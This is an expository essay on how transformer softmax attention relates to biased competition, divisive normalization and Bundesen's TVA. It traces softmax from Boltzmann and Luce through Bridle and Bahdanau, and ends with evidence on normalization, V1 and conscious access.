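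Something like competition for control over behaviour can still occur in a transformer, at the position used to produce the output. In a language model this is the last token. In many image classifiers it is the class token, an extra vector that collects information from the vectors for parts of the image. A token can hardly affect the output if it has almost no attention weight at this position in any head or layer and no other position passes on its content. But this requires the token to lose many separate competitions, and no mechanism makes their results agree. Duncan and colleagues' integrated competition hypothesis, by contrast, requires one object to win across many brain systems.

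### Where the bias comes from

Working memory holds the attentional template before the stimuli appear, and the template can favour the same object in several brain areas at once. Rolls and Deco (2006) treat attention and working memory in a single theory.

A query does a similar job, but each position computes a new one from its current vector in every head of every layer. Queries at neighbouring positions may favour entirely different tokens, and they don't have to persist after the layer.

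Text earlier in the input can partly make up for this. If an instruction to find all the dates comes before a document, information from the instruction can reach many later positions and shape their queries in a similar way. The instruction then works rather like a template, although each position retrieves it separately.

An image classifier doesn't have even this. Its class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so its first query is always the same. Later queries depend on the image, but the network receives no input specifying whether the user is looking for a bicycle or a dog, so any template it has was fixed during training.

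The attention formula does not require this difference. *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (Vaishnav, 2023) describes GAMR, a network that solves visual reasoning puzzles by shifting its attention several times and storing what it selects in a memory. An internally generated query guides each shift. This query is much closer to a template, but it depends on a memory and a controller that the standard transformer lacks.

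### Competition takes time in cortex

In the V4 recordings, neurons typically began to respond about 70 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared. Reynolds and colleagues measured the effects of attention between 120 and 270 milliseconds, when they usually saw such effects. In the IT recordings, the choice of target also affected the response only after an initial phase.

An attention head calculates its weights in one step and has no such early phase. The 1999 model does include time, but uses it in a very limited way. If the inputs are constant and the neuron starts at zero, the solution of its equation is

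y(t) = y∞ · (1 − exp(−(E + I + A)t))

where y∞ is the steady response. The firing rate climbs smoothly to the weighted average and stays there. It can't rise and then fall, as it did in IT neurons when the animal was looking for their poor picture. For that, the attentional gain would have to arrive late, or the inputs would have to suppress one another over time. The head and the 1999 model are therefore most alike in the final state and leave out much of how cortex reaches it.

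A transformer has many layers, and each can correct the selection made by the one before. A 12-layer network runs 12 rounds of competition, each with different queries and keys. Within a single pass, however, a later layer can't send a signal back to an earlier one. When a language model writes text, each new token becomes part of its input, which is a kind of feedback. But the vectors already computed for earlier tokens don't change, because those positions can't attend to later ones.

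### Do vision transformers group or select?

A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that "attention" is the wrong name for the mechanism in these networks.

Part of Mehrani and Tsotsos's argument concerns the formula for self-attention. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well two patches match, and the output moves each patch's vector towards those of its best matches, so patches with similar features become even more alike. Vision scientists call this grouping by similarity, and it is one reason people see red dots scattered among green ones as a single figure. Mehrani and Tsotsos identify the calculation in each transformer layer with one round of relaxation labelling, a method from the 1970s that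 repeatedly adjusts the interpretations of neighbouring parts of an image until they are consistent.

This describes some layers better than others. Queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so a high score means that two patches match in a way the network has learned, not necessarily that they look alike. A patch of wheel could attend to a patch of road. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) analysed the product of the two matrices, which determines how features in one patch match features in another. In many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify images, early layers attended more to similar patches. Pan and colleagues also point out that attending to dissimilar patches can provide useful context.

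Mehrani and Tsotsos also argue that these networks are purely feed-forward. Human attention depends on goals and expectations as well as on the stimulus, and a network that receives only an image has no access to the viewer's goals. They reason that it could at best have bottom-up attention, which makes an odd item stand out. This is convincing for image classifiers, but it applies less well to a model that also receives an instruction, because the goal is then part of the input.

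Mehrani and Tsotsos tested both claims on five families of trained vision transformers, called ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT, without adding anything to them. For grouping, they made 1,800 images with four rows of shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in a single feature, such as hue, size or orientation. For each entry of an attention layer's output, they compared its average value over the shapes in one group, G₁, with its average over the other, G₂:

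grouping index = |G₁ − G₂| / (G₁ + G₂)

The index is 0 if the layer responds equally to the groups and 1 if it responds to only one. In a standard ViT, it was above 0.2 for every feature in every layer, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. Nearly all layers of the other networks also scored clearly above zero. The shapes stood out less and less from the background in later layers of the standard ViT, which suggests that the network was mixing the shapes with the background.

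These scores show that the output distinguishes the two groups, but they are weak evidence that attention brought each group's members together. The index would be positive even if each patch attended only to itself, because each patch's output would still reflect its own hue.

The second experiment is more relevant to biased competition. It used 2,514 artificial images, each a grid of 49 items in which one differed in colour, orientation or size. People notice such an item almost at once. To test whether the networks also singled it out, Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged all the entries of an attention layer's output at each location and treated the result as a map of what stood out. They checked the highest point on the map, masked it, moved to the next highest, and counted how many steps it took to reach the odd item.

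A standard ViT would find the odd item by chance within 15 steps about 6% of the time and within 100 steps about 40%. In most of the networks, the maps from the attention layers did no better than chance. Items with an odd colour were easier to find than items with an odd size or orientation. Maps taken after the attention layer's output was added to the residual stream did better, about as well as convolutional networks built to predict what stands out.

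The results were also poor on 2,001 photographs that each showed similar objects and one that differed, the target. The target should score higher on the map than the other objects, but it scored lower in every layer of every network except the later layers of two versions of BEiT.

The networks may have represented the odd item in a way that this method misses. The output's entries can be positive or negative, so an item with a distinctive pattern can have an unremarkable average. Mehrani and Tsotsos avoided the more common maps of the softmax weights one token gives to the others. They wanted to know which parts of the image affect later processing, and the weights are only part of what determines that.

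The choice of network and attention map seems to matter. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, picked the odd item out of artificial displays. DINO was not among the five families in the 2023 study. So self-attention seems able to make an unusual item stand out, although many trained networks evidently don't use it for that.

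Grouping and selection are also compatible. In biased competition theory, the competition is mostly between whole objects, so the visual system has to group the parts of each object. Early layers that group similar patches could prepare for a later competition between objects. Self-attention would then model a different stage of vision, and the grouping wouldn't rule out selection elsewhere in the network.

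### Testing what the weights do

A defender of the word "attention" can reply that the right test is whether changing the attention weights changes performance on a task in the way the theory predicts. Resemblance to human gaze doesn't establish this, because a map can look like human gaze and have no effect on what the network does, or look nothing like it and still determine which information reaches the output. Neuroscientists apply the same test to the brain when they stimulate areas that help to control gaze, such as the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus, and measure whether the animal then detects things better at the corresponding location.

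Part of this test is trivial for a single head, because raising one token's score while the values stay fixed must move the output towards that token's value. Whether the whole network's behaviour changes accordingly is an open question, since other heads and the residual stream may carry the same information.

Dallain and colleagues tested how useful DINO's weights are for recognising objects. They did not retrain the network or add anything to it, but built a selection procedure around it:

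1. They passed the whole image through DINO and recorded how much weight the class token gave to each of the 196 patches in the last layer, taking the highest value from any head.
2. They found the patch with the most weight and revealed a square of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 patches around it.
3. They suppressed that area of the map, so that the next choice would fall somewhere else.
4. They repeated this to make ten versions of the image, each with one more square visible, and passed each version through the network to classify it.

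As a control, they also revealed squares at random locations. Ten of the smaller squares cover at most 90 patches, or 46% of the image. When regions were chosen by attention, the network kept most of its full-image accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. Regions chosen using DINO's weights were more informative than those chosen by models built to predict where people look.

This is better evidence of selection than a similar-looking map, because the chosen regions were useful. Dallain and colleagues also cite a finding that hiding up to half of the patches, starting with those that get the least attention, barely affects a vision transformer's accuracy.

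But the experimenters' procedure did much of the selecting outside the network. Softmax only ranked the patches. The procedure discarded the low-ranked ones and prevented the same area from being selected twice. It also calculated the map once per image, so the ranking could not change with the task. The experiment shows that the weights contain information about what is worth looking at. It does not test the main claims of biased competition, that one stimulus suppresses the response to another and that a change of goal can reverse the outcome.

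### Adding a memory

Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025) came closer to testing those claims in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, but only after changing the transformer considerably. They added a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one time step to the next. It has a separate slot for each patch of the image, and its contents at one time step multiply the queries, keys and values at the next.

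The network's task was one that laboratories often give to monkeys. Each trial had seven time steps. A cue appeared at one of two locations, followed by a blank screen and then four striped patches, one in each quarter of the image. In half of the trials, one patch later tilted, and the network had to report the change. The cue's appearance indicated the probability (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) that any change would occur at the cued location. The network learned only from rewards for correct answers at the end of a trial.

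With a 100% cue, the network detected a tilt of 10 degrees about 50% of the time at the cued location and about 15% of the time elsewhere. The difference almost disappeared with a 25% cue, which is uninformative because there are four locations. More reliable cues also made the network slightly faster.

During a trial, nearly all the weight went to the cued location when the cue appeared and stayed there during the blank. The weights evened out when the four patches appeared, then shifted back towards the cued location just before a change was due. Morgan and colleagues compare the even phase with recordings in which attention has little effect on a neuron's first response to a stimulus. The concentration of weight on the cued location during the blank is the clearest sign of something like a template, because nothing was on the screen to guide it.

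They then tested causality by forcing the weights towards a chosen location. Doing this at the moment of the change altered how often and how quickly the network reported a change, but doing it while the cue was on the screen had very little effect. Stimulating the superior colliculus in monkeys gives a similar pattern. The timing of the effect is more informative than its existence, since interfering with an important component of a network at a critical moment will usually change the network's behaviour in some way.

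Some of the resemblance comes from the design. Each of the network's four patches contains one of the four stimuli, so each stimulus has its own token and memory slot, and the network never has to separate one object from another. Two stimuli never share a patch, so there is no direct equivalent of two bars inside one receptive field. The task also rewards using the cue, because the stripes are noisy and the cue shows where a change is likely.

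Morgan and colleagues trained two more versions with correct answers instead of rewards. Both did reasonably well at the task, but they responded to large changes regardless of the cue, and forcing their weights had little effect. The way a network learns can matter as much as its structure.

The most interesting comparison is between two ways of connecting the memory. In one alternative, Morgan and colleagues added the memory's queries and keys to those from the image instead of multiplying them. If X marks vectors from the image and H marks vectors from memory, a score is then

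(q_X + q_H) · (k_X + k_H) = q_X·k_X + q_H·k_X + q_X·k_H + q_H·k_H

The first term is the ordinary score. The second compares what is in memory with what is now in the image, as an attentional template would. The last depends only on memory, so after exponentiation it multiplies a patch's drive by a gain that doesn't depend on what the patch contains. The attention field in the 2009 model does the same.

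The additive version's design matches the brain models better. The multiplicative version rescales each feature's contribution to the score, and also rescales the image's values, which attention leaves unchanged in the 1999 model. But the multiplicative version behaved most like a monkey. Morgan and colleagues report that the additive version showed only a moderate effect of the cue and a weak tendency to shift its weights before a change.

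## Did softmax attention descend from these models of the brain?

Softmax attention probably did not descend from these models. Softmax reached transformers through probability theory and speech recognition, and the papers that brought it into attention don't appear to draw on models of visual cortex. Machine learning researchers took the word "attention" from psychology, along with a loose picture of someone looking from one thing to another. But psychologists already had a rule very similar to a query-key product by 1990. Neuroscientists later took softmax from machine learning.

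### From physics to translation

The exponential formula comes from nineteenth-century physics. In a system at temperature T, the Boltzmann distribution makes the probability of a state with energy E proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. Dividing exp(−E/kT) by its sum over all states gives the probability. This is a softmax with −E as the score and kT as the temperature, a term machine learning took from physics.

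In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a similar rule for choices. Each option x has a positive strength v(x), and a person picks it with probability

P(x) = v(x) / Σ_y v(y)

Luce derived this rule from an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Writing the strengths as exponentials turns the rule into softmax, so softmax attention obeys the axiom too. In the earlier example, "chicken" had a weight of 0.665 and "road" 0.245. Removing "it" would change the weights to 0.731 and 0.269 but leave their ratio at 2.72.

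Luce's axiom fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose someone takes a car half the time and a blue bus half the time, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. We'd expect the person to keep taking the car about half the time, but Luce's rule predicts a third. An attention head follows Luce's rule here, because a second token with the same key takes weight from every other token, not just from its duplicate.

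Softmax got its name from Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990). Bridle worked on speech recognition at a British government laboratory and wanted the outputs of a classifying network to be probabilities, so they had to be positive and sum to one. The logistic function already did this for two classes, and the normalised exponential extended it to many. Bridle chose the name because the function is a smooth version of picking the maximum. He added that if the inputs were already positive, it might be better to divide them by their total, as Luce's rule does.

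Bridle also derived softmax from a standard statistical problem. If each class forms a round Gaussian cloud of the same size and all classes are equally likely, the probability that a data point belongs to each class is a softmax of scores based on its squared distance from the clouds' centres. Training the centres in a network based on this model to discriminate between ten classes of speech sound raised its accuracy on new data from 68% to 78%.

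Softmax is also convenient for training. With the scoring method Bridle recommended, the error signal for each score is just the output minus the target. If the outputs are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the first class is correct, the signals are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090.

None of this relied on neurons. Bridle conceded that some of the networks might not be very "neural", but wrote that "this is engineering, not biology". The 15 references cover speech recognition, statistics and artificial networks, and don't include Luce or Grossberg. One is the 1985 paper on Boltzmann machines, networks that learn using the Boltzmann distribution, but Bridle cites it for its training criterion, not as the source of the formula. *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, from 1991, likewise recommends softmax for turning unnormalised log probabilities into probabilities.

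That same year, Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton used softmax in their "mixture of experts", where a gating network assigned a weight to each of several small "expert" networks, depending on the input. A weighted average of the experts' outputs has the same form as an attention head's output, although the weights apply to networks instead of tokens.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced softmax attention over a text. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. The paper's translator kept a vector for every source word. Before it produced each new word, a small network scored every source position against the translator's current state. Softmax turned the scores into weights, and the translator received the weighted average of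 the vectors.

They interpreted each weight as the probability that the new word translates a given source word, which makes the average an expected value. The smooth weighting also let them train the scoring network together with the rest of the model. Translating a word often requires information from more than one source word. When "the man" is translated as "l'homme", for example, the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the word "man". Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the new design raised the score for agreement with human translations from 17.82 to 26.75.

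Bahdanau and colleagues call their scores energies, a term from physics, although here a higher energy means a higher weight. They say that the mechanism intuitively implements attention, but all their reasons concern translation. Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which he would look back and forth between two texts. He also said that Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the final drafts. About six weeks after the translation paper, Graves and colleagues published a network that read from an external memory using softmax weights. They had reached much the same idea from a different starting point, and compared their content-based lookup with Hopfield networks, an older model of associative memory.

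"Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, cites 40 works, none of them from neuroscience or psychology. Vaswani and colleagues justified self-attention by the computation each layer needs, how much of it can run in parallel and how far a signal must travel between distant words. The number of successive steps grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network but is fixed in a self-attention layer. The researchers preferred dot products to Bahdanau's scoring network because dot products are faster. They gave no argument for softmax itself, which was already standard in attention.

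### From shunting networks to V1

The equation in the 1999 model of Reynolds and colleagues came from Grossberg's 1973 networks. Grossberg called them "shunting" because the inputs multiply the cell's activity, as they do in the standard equation for a neuron's membrane. In the simplest version, each cell's own input Iᵢ excites it and every other cell's input inhibits it, so its steady activity is

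xᵢ = B·Iᵢ / (A + Σ_k I_k)

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 1, where A is σ and B is the overall scale. It appeared 19 years before Heeger published his account of V1.

Grossberg also worked out what happens when the cells feed their outputs back to one another after the input has gone. Let f(x) be the signal a cell sends when its activity is x, let g(x) = f(x)/x, and let Xᵢ be cell i's share of the total activity. The shares then change according to

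dXᵢ/dt = B·Xᵢ Σ_k X_k [g(xᵢ) − g(x_k)]

If f is proportional to x, then g is constant and the shares never change. If f grows faster than that, as x² does, the most active cell has the largest g, and its share grows until it has all the activity. If f grows more slowly, the differences between the shares fade away. The same wiring can therefore store a pattern, select the most active cell or equalize the activity, depending on the shape of f. Changing the temperature of softmax covers part of this range, but softmax works in one step, without feedback.

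Grossberg, Srinivasan and Yazdanbakhsh (2015) were still using these networks in *Binocular fusion and invariant category learning due to predictive remapping*, where shunting cells normalise contrast in the relay between the eye and the cortex.

Heeger recalls in *Theory of cortical function* (2017) that he started from recordings of V1 neurons. For a single grating of contrast c, the normalization model's response curve is cⁿ/(cⁿ + σⁿ). Physiologists knew this curve well because Naka and Rushton had fitted it to recordings from fish retinas in 1966. Chemists had long used it to describe how molecules bind to a protein.

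### A query and a key in 1990

In 1990, the year Bridle's paper appeared, the psychologist Claus Bundesen published a theory of visual attention, usually called TVA. It gives each object x in view a weight

w_x = Σ_j η(x,j)·π_j

Here η(x,j) is the strength of the sensory evidence that x belongs to category j, such as red things, and π_j is how much that category matters at the moment. An object's share of processing is w_x divided by the sum of the weights of all the objects in view, as in Luce's rule.

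The sum is a dot product of the priorities π, which act as a query, and the evidence about an object, which acts as its key. Suppose someone wants red objects, with a priority of 1, and round ones, with a priority of 0.5. The table compares TVA's shares with a softmax of the same weights.

| Object | Evidence for red | Evidence for round | w | TVA share | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
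| Red O | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.867 | 0.750 |
| Green X | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.250 |

Doubling both priorities doubles both weights. TVA's shares stay the same because TVA divides the products themselves, so only the relative priorities matter. The softmax shares, however, become 0.900 and 0.100.

The resemblance extends to the values. TVA says that the visual system reaches the conclusion "x belongs to category i" at the rate

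v(x,i) = η(x,i)·β_i · w_x / Σ_z w_z

where β_i is a bias towards conclusions of that kind. The final fraction does the work of an attention weight, and η(x,i)·β_i does the work of an entry in a value vector. TVA therefore separates what makes an object worth selecting from what the system then reports about it. Someone can select by colour and report shape.

TVA differs from transformer attention in several ways. It uses the same evidence η for selecting and for reporting, while a transformer learns separate matrices for keys and values. TVA's priorities apply to the whole display and can last through a task, like an attentional template, while every position in a transformer has its own query. Above all, a transformer averages values, whereas in TVA the categorisations of objects race for places in a visual short-term memory that holds about four objects, and the slower ones are lost.

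The race is a possible mechanism for Luce's rule. If finishing times follow exponential distributions, the chance that a given runner finishes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. With rates of 30 and 10 per second, the faster runner wins three-quarters of the time. In 2005, Bundesen and colleagues proposed a neural version of TVA, in which an object's weight determines how many neurons represent it.

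### How neuroscience borrowed softmax

Nowlan and Sejnowski's 1995 model of area MT contains something even closer to an attention head. The model estimates how objects are moving from many local measurements, some of which are unreliable. One part estimates the velocity at each location. Another scores how useful each location is, applies a softmax across locations, and uses the results to weight the velocity estimates before adding them up. The scores depend only on the image, so the model has nothing like a query that could change with the task.

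In this case, the formula almost certainly came to neuroscience from machine learning. Nowlan was one of the inventors of the mixture of experts and had already studied "soft" competition, in which every competitor learns in proportion to how well it did, instead of only the winner learning.

Lee, Itti, Koch and Braun started from the normalization equation in 1999. They measured how well people judged simple patterns with full attention and while a second task occupied them. A model of competing visual filters fitted the results best when attention raised the exponents. In softmax terms, attention lowered the temperature instead of adding to a score. With drives of 2 and 1 and a negligible σ, raising the exponent from 2 to 3 increases the stronger filter's share from 0.80 to 0.89. But a higher exponent always helps the filter that is already ahead, so it can't make the weaker stimulus win,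 whereas attention often does in biased competition experiments.

In 2008 Kouh and Poggio proposed that one circuit could perform several of the operations that models of object recognition need. Its output is

y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢᵖ / (k + (Σᵢ xᵢ^q)^r)

The exponents determine what the formula computes. Suppose first that p is q + 1, r is 1, every wᵢ is 1 and k is negligible. The output then approaches the larger input as q increases. For inputs of 3 and 1, it is 2.50 when q is 1, 2.80 when q is 2 and 2.98 when q is 4. An attention head computes the same weighted average if each input is its own value and has a score of q · ln xᵢ.

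If p is instead 1, q is 2 and r is ½, the output measures how closely the pattern of inputs matches the pattern of weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, inputs of 3 and 4 give 1.0, while inputs of 5 and 0 give 0.6. Neurons tuned to a particular shape or direction behave this way.

In *Biophysical Models of Neural Computation*, Knoblich, Bouvrie and Poggio (2007) tested whether spiking neurons could perform both tuning and an approximate maximum. They simulated a small circuit with two inputs, representing each unit by 100 cells. They ruled out feedback within the circuit as too slow, because recordings suggest that each visual area has only about 10 to 20 milliseconds to process its input. Changing the strengths of some connections switched the circuit between the two operations. The input excited the inhibitory cells almost twice as strongly for the maximum as for tuning. Knoblich and colleagues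 mention normalization circuits, the biased competition model and older work on shunting inhibition as related proposals, so neural modeling had connected these ideas by 2007.

They call the first operation "softmax", and so does Heeger, which has caused some confusion. In the supplement to his 2017 paper, Heeger writes that normalization can approximate max pooling, "also called softmax", and cites Kouh and Poggio. Max pooling outputs a single number, the strongest of several responses, whereas Bridle's softmax outputs a set of weights. Heeger's remark therefore supports the idea that cortex can pick out the strongest input, but he isn't claiming that cortex computes the softmax used in transformers.

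### Could cortex compute a softmax anyway?

The division is the easier part. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, analyse a circuit that settles on the normalization equation exactly. Leaving out the time constants, its simplest form for excitatory cells y and inhibitory cells a is

dyᵢ/dt = −√aᵢ · yᵢ + b·zᵢ

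daᵢ/dt = −aᵢ + b₀²σ² + Σ_k W_ik · y_k² · a_k

where z is the input drive, b and b₀ are gains and W sets the normalization pool. When the activity stops changing, the first equation gives yᵢ = b·zᵢ/√aᵢ, so yᵢ²aᵢ = b²zᵢ². Putting this into the second gives

yᵢ² = b²zᵢ² / (b₀²σ² + Σ_k W_ik b²z_k²)

The firing rate is yᵢ² when the drive is positive. The inhibitory cells adjust how quickly the excitatory cells lose their activity until the ratio is correct, so no single cell has to compute the division. Rawat and colleagues proved that this version returns to its steady state after small disturbances, whatever its parameters. If b differs between cells, it acts like an attention field, since it multiplies the drive in both the numerator and the denominator.

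The circuit squares its drives, however, and a true softmax needs an exponential. Noisy spiking might provide it. In 2013 Nessler, Maass and colleagues modelled cells whose firing rate is exp(u − I), where u is a cell's own input and I is inhibition shared by the whole group. If I rises until the total firing rate reaches a fixed value, each cell's share is exactly the softmax of the inputs. The inhibition only has to subtract, because subtracting before an exponential is the same as dividing after it. But it must track the logarithm of a sum of exponentials quite accurately, which would be difficult for real inhibitory cells.

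Saturation, at least, may not need a dedicated dividing circuit. In *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, Lian and Burkitt (2025) trained a two-layer network on patches of natural images, with a self-regulating term H(s) limiting each unit's response s. The response of an isolated unit with drive L settles where L = s + H(s), so if H rises steeply, the response levels off as contrast increases. The trained units resembled V1 cells and showed this saturation. The model accounts well for gain control, but contrast saturation alone explains little about how a network chooses between inputs.

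Two proposals from 2026 connect cortex to softmax more directly, though neither requires cortex to compute softmax exactly. Varma (2026), in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition*, suggests that the brain approximates softmax through divisive normalization when it settles on the next speech sound or word, with a power law replacing the exponential. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) maps the parts of an attention head onto columns of cortical neurons, but uses "Softmax" for a functional role that other functions could also fill. This mapping is a reasonable way to compare how the two systems are organised, but it can't establish whether cortex computes softmax itself.

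The normalisation pool is the hardest part to match. All these circuits normalise across cells that are active together, and Knoblich's has just two inputs, whereas a transformer normalises across a sequence that may contain many thousands of tokens. To do the same with speech, a brain would have to keep a separate key and value for every earlier word, compare all the keys with the current query and add up the results, even though the words arrived one at a time.

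Some researchers have looked outside the visual cortex for a solution. In 2022 Whittington, Warren and Behrens showed that a modified transformer closely resembles a model of the hippocampus, which stores memories of events. In their account, softmax could act across neurons that each represent one stored memory. In 2023 Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov proposed that astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that touch a great many synapses, could accumulate the divisor over time. Both ideas address the problem of time, but nobody has yet established a mechanism by which the brain normalises over a whole sequence.

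### Borrowing, common ancestry or convergence

Machine-learning researchers acknowledged neuroscience when they borrowed normalization from it. In 2009, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun added a layer to image-recognition networks that divides each response by the activity around it, and they credited models from computational neuroscience. The papers on softmax attention contain no similar acknowledgement.

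The brain models could have influenced softmax attention without being cited, because researchers also learn ideas in conversation. Sejnowski co-wrote both the 1985 paper on Boltzmann machines and the 1995 model of MT, and many of the people who developed neural networks knew some neuroscience. But the brain models aren't necessary to explain any of the steps towards softmax attention, since Bridle needed probabilities, Bahdanau needed a trainable alignment, and Vaswani needed speed.

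The formula is also evidence against borrowing. A copy usually keeps some peculiarities of the original, but the attention mechanisms of 2014 and 2017 lacked the most distinctive parts of Heeger's equation, its σ and its power law. Designers began adding a counterpart of σ only years later.

Softmax and Heeger's equation do have a common ancestor in statistical physics, but a remote one. Chemists can derive the binding curve c/(c + K) from the Boltzmann distribution for a site that is either empty or occupied. Naka and Rushton fitted the same curve, with σ in place of K. Written in terms of the logarithm of c, it is the logistic function, which Bridle generalised to softmax. But a great deal of science shares this ancestor, and it doesn't explain why anyone would use either formula for attention.

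That leaves convergence as the best explanation. V1 has to keep its responses in range and Bridle's network had to produce probabilities, and dividing by a total is about the simplest way to do either. Both fields could have found so simple a solution without having much else in common. Transformer attention resembles TVA more closely than it resembles divisive normalization. Both TVA and transformer attention multiply a measure of what is sought by a measure of what is present, divide by the total, and keep separate information about the selected item. If any older theory anticipated the transformer's attention, it was TVA, which Bundesen developed to explain what people report seeing in a brief display, not how neurons fire.

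## Is divisive normalization tied to conscious access in the brain?

Normalization cannot by itself be a sign of conscious access, because it also happens in anaesthetised animals and even inside single light-sensitive cells. It may influence what people become aware of, since it changes the strength of the signals reaching later stages of the brain. The best evidence for a link comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception switches from one to the other every few seconds. But the models that explain rivalry add other mechanisms to normalization, and those mechanisms make one image dominate perception.

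### A computation found almost everywhere

In 2012 Matteo Carandini and David Heeger proposed that normalization is a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that nervous systems use in many places for different purposes. Their examples go far beyond visual cortex.

A fruit fly's smell receptors send signals to a region called the antennal lobe. An odour that doesn't excite a neuron there can still suppress the neuron's response to an odour that does. The suppressing odour adds to the divisor, so it has the same effect as a larger σ.

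Normalization in the retina helps the eye cope with light levels that vary about ten-billion-fold between an overcast night and a sunny day. When the background gets brighter, a turtle's cone cell needs more light to produce the same response. This keeps the cell sensitive to small differences around the current light level. Much of this adjustment happens within a single cell.

The same equation describes how neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex represent the value of an eye movement. A neuron fires more when its target offers more juice, and less when other targets offer more. If σ is 1, a target worth 2 units produces a response of 2/3 on its own, but 2/5 next to another target worth 2. Louie and Glimcher (2019) also describe normalization as widely documented across brain regions and senses.

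These systems share a computation but may not share a mechanism. In flies, blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA greatly reduces the suppression between odours, but in V1, blocking one main type of GABA receptor leaves contrast saturation unchanged. Finding the same equation in two places therefore doesn't show that both contain the same circuit, let alone that both have the same role in consciousness.

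Many of the classic recordings of normalization came from anaesthetised animals, though the recordings of value and attention came from awake monkeys performing a task. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon tested the model on V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques in 1997, and other groups found similar effects in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised ferrets. If anaesthesia abolishes conscious access, normalization is not sufficient for it.

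Whether normalization is necessary for conscious access is harder to test, because the retina has already normalized everything a person sees. When Bloem and colleagues (2018) asked people to remember the contrast of visual patterns, they found normalization between patterns in perception, but none between patterns held in memory or between a remembered pattern and a visible one. People can usually report what they are holding in mind, so several items can be reportable without normalizing one another.

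### Attention to things people don't see

Robert Kentridge and his colleagues have shown that attention can act on stimuli that people don't report seeing. In 1999 they tested GY, a man with damage to V1 who had blindsight, meaning he could respond correctly to some stimuli in a region where he reported seeing nothing. A cue showing a target's likely location helped him respond to the target, even when he reported no awareness of it.

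One objection is that GY attended to a place and not to the unseen target. A 2008 experiment by Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood partly answers this. People with normal vision judged the colour of a ring that appeared just after a disc and made the disc invisible. The disc's colour affected how quickly they responded, and the effect was larger when they attended to the disc's location. So attention changed how the brain processed a feature of something they hadn't seen.

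Brain imaging shows a similar effect in V1. Bahrami, Lavie and Rees (2007), in *Attentional Load Modulates Responses of Human Primary Visual Cortex to Invisible Stimuli*, gave people an easy or a demanding task at the centre of gaze while invisible images appeared further out. V1 responded less to the invisible images during the demanding task.

None of these experiments measured normalization directly. But if attention works by biasing competition between stimuli, as assumed in the 2009 model, some of that competition occurs among stimuli that never reach awareness.

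### V1 when an image disappears from view

Researchers disagree about whether activity in V1 follows awareness. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception*, Polonsky, Blake and colleagues showed people a higher-contrast pattern in one eye and a lower-contrast pattern in the other. The imaging signal from V1 fluctuated strongly as perception switched between the two. In monkeys, however, only about 20% of neurons in V1 and V2 changed their firing as perception switched, according to the review *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression* (Sterzer, Stein and colleagues, 2014).

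*Spikes, BOLD, Attention, and Awareness* (Boynton, 2011) discusses several possible reasons for this mismatch. Imaging may reflect electrical activity other than spikes, pick up feedback that arrives late, or pool many effects too weak to notice in single neurons. The mismatch may also come only from differences in how researchers designed and interpreted their experiments.

Watanabe, Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Attention but not awareness modulates the BOLD signal in the human V1*, suspected that attention was being confounded with awareness, since people tend to attend to what they see. They varied the two separately, using continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye can hide an image shown to the other for many seconds. The target stayed visible when it was shown to the same eye as the patterns and disappeared when it was shown to the other eye.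 To vary attention in each case, they had people either report whether they could see the target or search for letters at the centre of the screen.

Attending to the target clearly raised the V1 signal, whether or not the target was visible. Visibility made no significant difference. If this is right, V1 response gain can change a good deal without any change in awareness.

But the earlier study may have found no significant difference because it was too small. Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger (2013), in *Continuous flash suppression modulates cortical activity in early visual cortex*, used a very similar design with about 250 trials per condition, compared with about 90 in the earlier study. They found a stronger V1 response when the target was visible. When it was invisible, the response was no greater than for the flashing patterns alone. They concluded that the patterns reduce the gain of V1's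 response to the target, as in other forms of visual masking.

Sterzer and colleagues find the larger study more convincing. They add that some targets in the 2011 study's "invisible" condition may have remained faintly visible, and that the visible and invisible blocks each contained a few trials of the other kind, which could have hidden a difference. But they note that visibility affected V1 much less than attention did. Watanabe told RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, that the debate over V1 was not fully settled.

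Recordings from individual neurons now show that flash suppression can be very strong in V1. In *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) imaged 3,004 orientation-tuned neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys viewed a striped grating with one eye and either nothing or a flashing mask with the other. The mask reduced the strength of orientation tuning by 84% in one monkey and 61% in the other. Tuning disappeared in neurons that preferred the eye seeing the mask and survived best in those that preferred the eye seeing the grating.

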